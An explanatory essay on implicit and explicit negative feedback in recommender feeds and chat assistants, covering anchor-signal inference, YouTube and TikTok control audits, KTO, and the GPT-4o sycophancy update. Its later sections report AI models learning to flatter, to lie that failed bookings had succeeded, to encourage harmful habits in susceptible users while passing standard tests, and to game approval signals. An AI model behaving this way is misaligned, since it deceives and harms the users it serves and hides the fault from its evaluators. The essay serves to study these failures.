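A person scrolling through a content feed has little reason to flag a bad post because they can scroll past it, whereas a person typing with their eyes has to delete a wrong word before they can carry on. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou seldom like or dislike anything, and that a skip is usually the only feedback they give.

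Feeds therefore learn mostly from clicks, viewing time, replies and shares, which the industry calls engagement. Engagement shows what people did, which can differ from what they valued. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) points out that someone may reply to a post because it made them angry, click on it to find out more, or watch addictive videos out of temptation.

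Engagement can be a misleading signal for a feed even when users always choose what they like best. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which users tend to like popular items moderately, and a few would love niche ones. If those few are rare enough, a feed that maximises engagement never shows the niche items. An alternative feed starts by showing one item of each kind, then switches to popular items for users who don't seem to want the niche ones. When the platform values future visits almost as much as today's, this feed loses 0.12% of engagement but gives users 53% more value. A platform that measures only engagement has little reason to switch, because it counts a click the same whether the user likes the item or loves it.

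### Using one button to interpret everything else

Users complain less often than they click, but a complaint is more direct evidence of what they think. On Twitter, users could press "see less often" on a notification about a post. Milli and colleagues used this button as an anchor signal in a study later included in Milli's thesis. They assumed that users never press it on a post they value, and used the presses to work out what all the other behaviour meant.

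Suppose, for example, that users flag 2% of the posts they don't value and none of the posts they do. The learner can't observe which posts users value, but it can count flags. If users flag 0.8% of the posts they reply to, they didn't value 0.8% / 2% = 40% of those posts. If they flag 0.2% of the posts they retweet, they didn't value 10% of those. In this example, a retweet is therefore better evidence of value than a reply.

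If users sometimes flag posts they value, the formula becomes

share of posts not valued = (observed flag rate − flag rate for valued posts) / (flag rate for unvalued posts − flag rate for valued posts)

The example assumes that people who retweet a post they don't value are as likely to flag it as anyone else. But someone who retweets a post to criticise it may feel that they have already complained. If retweeters flag only 1% of the posts they don't value, the same flag rate of 0.2% means that they did not value 20% of the posts they retweeted, and the learner could not distinguish the two cases using the flags alone.

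### The theorem and its assumptions

Let V be 1 if the user valued a post and 0 if not. Let A be 1 if they pressed the anchor button and 0 if not, and let B stand for everything else they did, such as clicking and replying. The goal is to find P(V | A, B), the probability that the user valued the post given all their behaviour.

Milli and colleagues prove that a learner can calculate this from P(A, B) and P(A | V, B). The first is how often each combination of behaviour occurs, which a platform can count. The second is how often people press the button after each combination, both when they value the post and when they don't. The theorem needs only the first of these assumptions, and the other two reduce how much the designer has to know:

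1. **The button is sensitive to value.** Whatever else people did, they press at different rates for posts they value and posts they don't: P(A=1 | V=1, B) ≠ P(A=1 | V=0, B).
2. **The button comes last in the chain.** Pressing it does not cause any of the other behaviour. The designer then needs press rates only for the few things that directly influence pressing, such as having opened the post.
3. **A press means the same thing whatever came before it.** Once someone has pressed, knowing whether they had opened the post tells the learner nothing more about its value: P(V=1 | A=1, earlier behaviour) = P(V=1 | A=1).

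To see why the theorem holds, take one combination of behaviour, b, such as clicking and then replying. The learner wants to know how often b occurs with posts people value and how often with posts they don't. It can count how often b occurs with and without a press:

P(A=1, b) = P(V=1, b) × P(A=1 | V=1, b) + P(V=0, b) × P(A=1 | V=0, b)

P(A=0, b) = P(V=1, b) × P(A=0 | V=1, b) + P(V=0, b) × P(A=0 | V=0, b)

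These are two equations with two unknowns, P(V=1, b) and P(V=0, b). They have a single solution unless people press equally often in both cases, which the assumption of sensitivity to value rules out.

The theorem is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, because the press rates in P(A | V, B) depend on what people value. Nobody can measure those rates, so the designer has to assume them.

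### Setting the missing numbers

Under all three assumptions, the designer needs four quantities. Milli and colleagues counted how often each combination of behaviours occurred in three days of data on notifications that Twitter's algorithms sent to users' phones. They set the probability that a user valued a post to 0 for flagged posts and 0.5 overall.

The last quantity is how often people open or click on posts they value, and how often they do so with posts they don't. The paper estimates this by comparing two older sets of Twitter notifications, one sent at random and one chosen by a recommendation algorithm. It assumes that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. It also assumes that people react to posts they value in the same way in both sets, and likewise for posts they don't value.

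Suppose users clicked on 4% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones. The click rate for unvalued posts is then 4%. The rate for valued posts must be 16%, because half the chosen posts are valued and the average of 4% and 16% is 10%.

Milli and colleagues call this a rough method that needs care. For example, if Twitter had trained its algorithm to attract clicks, users might click more on the posts it chose without valuing them more. It is also hard to believe that nobody valued any of the random notifications.

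They say the choice of one half doesn't matter greatly, because it only rescales the results. In the invented example, suppose users flag 1% of all posts. If they don't value half of all posts, they must flag 2% of the unvalued ones, as before. If they don't value a quarter of all posts instead, the rate is 4%, and the share of unvalued posts falls from 40% to 20% for replies and from 10% to 5% for retweets. Retweets still rank above replies, so a feed that only ranks posts would put them in the same order. But the percentages depend on a number the designer chose.

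### What the model learned about retweets, replies and clicks

The designer also has to specify which behaviours influence which others. Milli and colleagues tried three versions of their model. In the simplest, all behaviours are independent once the learner knows whether the user valued the post. Another version recognises that some actions require others, such as opening a post before replying to it. The full model adds that clicking on or opening a post affects the chance of pressing "see less often". The table shows the probability that a user valued a post, given that they did each of these things:

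| Behaviour | All behaviours independent | Clicking and opening don't affect flags | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | −119% | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video in the post | −48% | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 36% | 57% | 93% |
| Marked it as a favourite | 58% | 67% | 95% |
| Retweeted | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| Retweeted with a comment | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Turned off notifications | −9,974% | −93% | −7% |

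A probability can't be negative, so a negative result shows that a model's assumptions don't fit the data. In the invented example, if users flagged 3% of some group of posts but only 2% of unvalued posts in general, the formula would give an unvalued share of 150% and a valued share of −50%. Milli and colleagues set negative results to zero before using them.

The middle column has a different problem. Clicking on a post looks like a sign of not valuing it, since 32% is below the starting figure of 50%. Milli and colleagues found that people were more likely to press "see less often" after clicking on or opening a post, probably because they needed to read it first. Clicked posts collected more flags partly because more people had read them. The full model corrects for this, and for whether the user visited the notifications tab, where the button was.

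The full model also accounts for combinations of behaviour. Spending a long time in the app suggests a 91% chance that the user valued the post if they entered the app by opening the notification. The chance is only 64% if they clicked on it from the notifications tab, since they were already using the app and that time has less to do with the post. A feed that gives each behaviour a fixed number of points can't make this distinction.

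The 100% for retweeting with a comment is suspicious, because people often add a comment to attack the post. Under the model's assumptions, the figure can only be this high if almost nobody who retweeted a post with a comment also flagged it. These users may have valued every post they retweeted this way, or they may have complained in the comment instead of using the button.

### Reasons for doubt about the anchor

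Milli and colleagues don't report whether their measure increases engagement, because they built it as an alternative to engagement. Instead they describe five kinds of evidence from a standard handbook on educational and psychological testing:

- whether the platform records enough kinds of behaviour to capture value at all
- whether people press buttons for the reasons the designer assumes
- whether the results fit together as expected
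- whether the measure agrees with other evidence, such as surveys of what users value
- what happens when a feed uses the measure, for example whether more people complain or leave

Their study focuses on whether the results are consistent. They expected every behaviour except turning off notifications to raise the probability of value above 50%, and a favourite to count for more than a click. The full model meets both expectations. This is only modest support for the model because they had revised it after an earlier version failed the same test, though they had an independent reason for the revision.

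They decided against using favourites as the anchor because people also use them to bookmark a post or to end a conversation. "See less often" is ambiguous too, since a user might press it because they have already seen the post elsewhere or because they get too many notifications. If users in the invented example also flag 0.1% of the posts they do value, the unvalued share falls only slightly for replies, from 40% to 37%, but nearly halves for retweets, from 10% to 5%. A small number of misleading presses most distorts the estimates for behaviour that rarely attracts flags.

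Because so few people press the button, a learner also has to combine data from many users. Someone who retweets ten posts a week and flags 0.2% of them gives the learner about one flag a year. That is too little data to estimate what a retweet means for that person, so the learner has to treat them as similar to everyone else. The people who press the button therefore determine how the learner interprets the retweets of people who never press it, even if those who press are unusually irritable or keen to tidy their feeds.

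Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of anchor also affects what "value" means. If the anchor were a button for reporting abuse, a valued post would be little more than one that people don't find abusive. With "see less often", a video that someone watches compulsively and never flags counts as valued. Besbes and colleagues note that the method estimates whether a user values something, not how much.

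### Mozilla's audit of YouTube

A platform can collect flags without doing much in response to them. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's controls changed what people saw. Volunteers installed a browser extension, and the researchers randomly assigned them to six groups. For five of the groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the group, or nothing in the control group. The sixth group did not get the button.

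Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. They rejected 30,314 videos, or about five each. The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and counted a pair as a bad recommendation if the two were too similar. One participant removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch, and YouTube was still recommending other medical stories in the same style three months later.

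Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 pairs. Tubefilter (2022) reports the share of bad recommendations in each group, and Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the reduction compared with the control group:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among the judged pairs | Share of bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 39% | – |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
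| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The 39% figure overstates how often recommendations were bad because, for most of the study, the researchers gave the assistants pairs with a wide range of predicted similarity, which included far more similar videos than a random sample would. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that about 2.3% of all pairs in the control group were bad. The comparison between groups is more informative than the rates.

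Mozilla suggests that users may interpret the two more effective controls as instructions and the two less effective ones as expressions of taste. Even after people pressed "Don't recommend channel", the clearest instruction, about 0.1% of later recommendations came from the rejected channel, compared with 0.4% in the control group. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some people had gone back to that channel through a search, but thought this unlikely to explain every case.

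YouTube rejected the findings and said that the method ignored how its controls work, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*. The objection has some merit, because the researchers had to decide how broadly a press should apply. Someone who rejects one political video may be tired of that presenter, that story or politics in general. Mozilla concedes that one press perhaps shouldn't remove a whole topic, and that what people watched afterwards may have justified some of the similar recommendations. But it replies that YouTube offers these controls as the way to avoid unwanted videos, so they should do that.

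DataEthics reports that 39.3% of people in Mozilla's survey felt the controls had no effect on their recommendations. People who believe this may stop using them.

How often people give feedback also depends on how easy a button is to press. YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the button Mozilla added took one. Mozilla found that participants with the added button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. A few very active people made these averages unreliable, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.

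### Tests with automated accounts

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) ran automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, and then repeatedly tried one way of getting rid of the topic. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, whereas in Mozilla's audit it prevented 11% of bad recommendations.

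Persistence is a more likely explanation for the different results than a change in YouTube, since Liu and colleagues collected their data in August 2022, about two months after Mozilla finished. Each time their accounts loaded the homepage, they flagged the first video they found on the topic, and they watched nothing else about it. Mozilla's participants flagged a handful of videos and otherwise watched whatever they liked, possibly including similar ones. The studies also measured different things. Mozilla's figures include the recommendations beside a video that was already playing, and Liu and colleagues found that none of their strategies had much effect on those.

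Both results can be right, because the button may work well for someone who presses it at every opportunity and do little for someone who presses it five times. Many people never press it because they don't know it exists, so the lack of a press from them doesn't show that they approve of what they see. In a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, Liu and colleagues found that 44% were unaware of "Not interested".

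In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok's mobile app, where "Not Interested" is hidden in the share menu or behind a long press. They developed a way to copy one account's viewing history to several new accounts, so they could treat accounts with identical histories differently and attribute any difference in their feeds to the treatment.

The original accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in the feed and watched only those on the topic. By the end, cooking made up 44.5% of a cooking account's feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. In an initial test, the researchers then ran copies of a cooking account through another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked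 them "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no history of watching cooking.

In the main experiment, the accounts that flagged videos watched each one first, much like the user who orders cake and then presses "that was a mistake". These accounts usually saw fewer videos on the topic than accounts that only skipped them, so TikTok's system evidently gave the flag more weight than the viewing.

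Kaplan and colleagues ran this experiment five times for each of three topics. They also tested what happened when an account stopped skipping or flagging videos on the topic and started watching them again. They counted the topic as having returned if the account saw significantly more of it than an account that kept skipping or flagging.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
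| Flagging reduced the topic more than skipping did | 3 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Topic returned after the account stopped skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Topic returned after the account stopped flagging | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues call these returns relapses, which fits someone who is trying to quit gambling and gives in to a betting video. But someone who was bored with recipes and later took up cooking again would want the topic back. Both people would flag videos for a while and then watch them, so this behaviour alone doesn't show whether the feed should follow the old flags or the new viewing. An option to block a topic until further notice would let the person quitting gambling decide before temptation arises.

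The researchers caution that real people have more than one interest, take actions that the accounts did not, and may be less persistent. They also point out that a statistically significant reduction may still fall short of what users expect. Someone who asks never to see betting videos again may think the button is broken if a few still appear.

Skips contain some of the same information as flags, but are a weaker signal. Pan and colleagues tested a version of Kuaishou's feed that took into account which videos users had watched for less than three seconds. In a seven-day trial, people with this feed used the "reduce similar videos" button 0.251% less than people with the old one. Answers to a satisfaction questionnaire also improved slightly, which makes it less likely that users had just given up on the button.

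### Changing the buttons

To make its negative feedback clearer, YouTube began a test in December 2025 that merged "dislike" and "not interested" into one control on Shorts, its feed of short videos. Some users saw the control labeled "dislike" and others saw "not interested", and everyone who pressed it got an optional survey. According to Android Central's *YouTube Shorts starts a 'dislike' test*, YouTube said that most people used the two buttons interchangeably and that some weren't sure how they differed. In Mozilla's audit, the two had almost the same effect on recommendations.

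In June 2026, YouTube announced that it was retiring the dislike button on Shorts and presented the change as part of a more precise way to shape a feed. Tubefilter quotes its explanation that a dislike could mean "anything from 'poor audio quality' to simply 'not my cup of tea'". The first complaint is about one video and the second may be about a whole genre, so a feed should respond to them differently. Republic World's *YouTube Just Quietly Buried the Dislike Button on Shorts* reports that people who press "Not interested" can now give a reason, for example that the video was irrelevant or boring.

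The dislike button remains on longer videos. In October 2026, after some users noticed that it had moved into a menu, YouTube said the change affected only creators viewing their own videos, according to Tom's Guide's *YouTube : fausse alerte, ce changement redouté n’aura finalement pas lieu*.

Asking for a reason follows a recommendation in Mozilla's report that people be able to explain why they are rejecting a video. If people answer, their reasons should help a learner work out what a press is about. YouTube says that simpler controls made it easier for people to give specific feedback in its experiments, but PPC Land notes that the announcement doesn't say how large those experiments were.

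Mozilla also recommended that labels describe what a control will do, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", instead of what the user feels. "Not interested" still describes a feeling. A viewer who presses it on a cooking video doesn't know whether they have asked for fewer cooking videos or just fewer videos from that cook.

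## Thumbs-down ratings in chat assistants

A thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer can affect how the model writes in future, whereas a dislike button in a feed affects which existing videos a person sees. The thumbs-down can also affect the answers other people get, because developers usually train one model for everyone.

### From a press to a training signal

In RLHF, the reward model normally learns from comparisons between two answers, but a user who presses thumbs-down has usually seen only one. The developer can instead train the reward model to predict whether an answer will get a good or a bad rating, and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

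*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains the language model directly on answers labelled good or bad, without a separate reward model. The name is short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with a reference point, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size.

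KTO first measures how far training has moved the model towards an answer:

shift = log(probability of the answer now / probability before training)

The reference point is the average shift of the answers the model now gives. Each rated answer then gets a score:

score of an approved answer = weight × σ(s × (shift − average shift))

score of a flagged answer = weight × σ(s × (average shift − shift))

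Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and s controls how quickly the score levels off. Training changes the model to raise these scores.

Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe and flags the answer. Let the weight and s both be 1, and the average shift 0.2. If training has made that recipe half as likely as before, its shift is −0.69 and its score is 0.71. If training has made it twice as likely, the score is only 0.38, so the model learns to give the recipe less often. The reference point discourages crude changes, because making an approved answer more likely doesn't improve its score if the average shift rises just as much. To improve the score, the model has to learn what was good about that answer in particular.

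The weights can correct for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. When there is one approved answer for every ten flagged ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting each approved answer 10 to 15 times as heavily as a flagged one, or less if avoiding bad answers matters most. In one test, they discarded 90% of the good answers and still got a better model than with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of answers. They made their labels by splitting each comparison into a good answer and a bad one, so the results show that a model can learn from such labels but not that users' ratings make good labels. Researchers have since adapted KTO for other purposes; *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on it to improve factual accuracy.

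KTO largely ignores labels that conflict strongly with what the model has learned. With s at 1 and an average shift of 0, a flag on an answer that training has made 150 times more likely has less than 3% of the effect of a flag on an answer whose probability hasn't changed. This helps if the user pressed the button by accident. But if the user was right, the model will hardly learn from the flag, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may ignore difficult examples the model needs.

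### What a thumbs-down refers to

A user might press thumbs-down because an answer was false, rude or a refusal, or because it showed them that their question was unclear. Written complaints give some idea of how common these reasons are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looks for feedback in users' messages in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots, while WildChat users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations.

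The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand. More than half of the users' messages in later turns contained feedback, very little of it praise. A thumbs-down could stand for any of the four kinds of negative feedback they found: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, explaining how to correct it, or asking for missing information.

Some complaints apply only to the person making them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The recipe may have been a good answer to the original question. The researchers had a language model sort real complaints, and it classified 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same thing. A human annotator agreed with 86% of the classifications in a sample. A developer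 who treats every thumbs-down as a fault in the answer could train a model to give everyone vegan recipes.

Refusals explain few of the complaints in the logs. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that fewer than 3% of answers were refusals, and that refusals were about as common before complaints as before praise. Unclear questions may explain a few more. In LMSYS, the questions that led to complaints were slightly worse than average, but in WildChat they were not.

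The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample, and the researchers noticed that users tended to praise a model for going along with inappropriate requests. In some LMSYS conversations, the praise was part of an attempt to get the model to do something harmful. A developer who rewards every praised answer would therefore reward some answers that went along with inappropriate requests.

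The comparisons of refusals, questions and toxicity relied on GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. In the fully hand-labelled conversations, it correctly classified only 55% of messages as praise, complaint or neither. The logs also don't record the dissatisfaction of people who gave up and left without complaining.

### Who presses

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart reaction that users of Meta's AI chatbot can add to an answer in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Hearts are most common in friendly chat, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. A model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly from a few kinds of conversation.

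People who rate often can also outweigh everyone else. Suppose 70% of users prefer a plain answer and 30% prefer a flattering one, but the second group rates answers three times as often. Then 56% of the ratings favour flattery. When ratings conflict and good and bad labels have equal weight, KTO moves the model towards the answer that most ratings favour, which here is the one that only 30% of users prefer. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that models could make people's tastes more alike by influencing what they like.

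### Whether complaints improve a model

Liu, Zhang and Choi trained two small language models on feedback from the logs. One method was KTO, with praise and complaints as the good and bad labels. For the others, they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to questions whose original answers had drawn complaints, and trained the small models to imitate them. In one version GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint, and in the other it saw only the question. These are the results with WildChat:

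| Training | Short questions: Vicuna | Short questions: Mistral | Complex questions: Vicuna | Complex questions: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

KTO helped Mistral but did little for Vicuna. A stronger model wrote the new answers, so comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of the complaints. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint improved results on short questions but worsened them on complex ones. One explanation the researchers suggest is that users had already specified exactly what they wanted in the complex questions. A model that had learned to guess unstated preferences may have followed those instructions less closely.

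Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the scoring instead. They planted errors in good answers to difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and code, then asked other models to improve the answers. The models fixed the error this often:

| What the researchers told the model | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
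| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Of these kinds of feedback, saying only that an answer is wrong is the closest to a thumbs-down. It helped both models, though less than an explanation did. Every answer in this test contained a planted error, so the feedback was always correct. If a real user gave a thumbs-down to a good pasta recipe, the model could change something that was already right.

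The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with full feedback had fixed the error, and asked a strong language model to choose between the two revisions. For the larger model's revisions, the judge chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. With real complaints from conversation logs, it did so only 34% of the time. Feedback led to more substantive changes, while the judge tended to favour stylistic ones. Liu, Zhang and Choi also used language models as judges, so their scores may have understated how useful the complaints were.

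The evidence is stronger for the planted errors than for the real complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an automatic check to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem. It agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). They tested only whether feedback helps a model revise an answer, though they expect the result to hold for training as well.

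### Why pleasing answers draw few flags

Users can flag only the mistakes they notice. Suppose they always notice a rude tone but notice only one factual error in ten, and they flag 5% of the answers in which they notice a fault. They would then flag 5% of correct but rude answers and 0.5% of friendly but wrong ones. Training a model to avoid flags would therefore penalize rudeness ten times as much as factual errors.

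Approval-based training signals have a similar weakness. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They labelled every answer without a heart as a 0, so silence after a good answer counted the same as silence after a bad one. The model tended to score refusals low, even when refusing was right, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

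However, its average score closely tracked changes in how often users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. The researchers had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. The link was weaker for thumbs-up ratings, and people who gave more thumbs-down ratings were less likely to return. These are correlations, so they don't show that answers that get hearts make people stay.

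Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the reward for predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million messages from users:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often users gave hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
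| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28% gain amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 answers. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. The trained versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, because answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart in the training data. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who hadn't finished talking. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell on Han and colleagues' own measures, although they say in their introduction that the 28% gain came while maintaining both.

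### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This behaviour is known as sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

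OpenAI explained what had happened in two statements. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

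In its second statement, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and so probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

Adding a new training signal can reduce the influence of an existing one, even if the existing one stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. With no weight on ratings, the frank answer scores higher. With a weight of 0.5, the frank answer gets 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95 and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05, so training favours flattery. In this example, the flattering answer scores higher at any weight above one third. OpenAI's statements don't include the real weights.

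Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI decided to release it.

OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, in such trials. If users rate flattering answers more highly, a model that has learned to flatter from those ratings will also do well in a trial that counts them. The trial could confirm that users approved of the answers, but it was a poor test of whether approval was the wrong thing to train for.

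OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to favour users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop training on ratings, and in the second it said the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

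Outsiders could check the model's behaviour. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and the model wrote affirmations celebrating hunger. But outsiders could not check the cause, because the statements include no training data or test results to separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Willison (2025) called the first statement "relatively thin". In a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe welcomed the second but called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

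### Training on simulated users

Several months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied what can happen when ratings are the main training signal. They started with a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model with KTO on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, then repeated the process with the new version. They tried four kinds of conversation, and in each the model learned a harmful way to get better ratings:

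- When users described a harmful habit they were tempted to continue, it encouraged them.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold, however extreme.
- When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it said that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

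The model was influencing the source of its own feedback, the problem that Armstrong and colleagues define formally. Flags also may not reveal the harm, as in the booking case, where the user was pleased when they gave the rating and would discover the problem only later.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The researchers then made the conversations about harmful habits more realistic by having only some users reward such answers. Even when these susceptible users were 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves. It encouraged their habits and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. At that rate, a developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

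Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training, even when every user had rewarded harmful answers. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed in ordinary safety training data, as much as three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour towards users with harmful habits, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

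Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect. In other conversations, it learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter had let through.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models and in early tests with a different training method. They blame the imperfect feedback rather than KTO. But they used only simulated users, and they concede that the simulated ratings are not typical of real ones in every setting. They argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. Their experiments can't show how large that minority is, or whether its ratings would be enough to teach a real chatbot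 the same behaviour.
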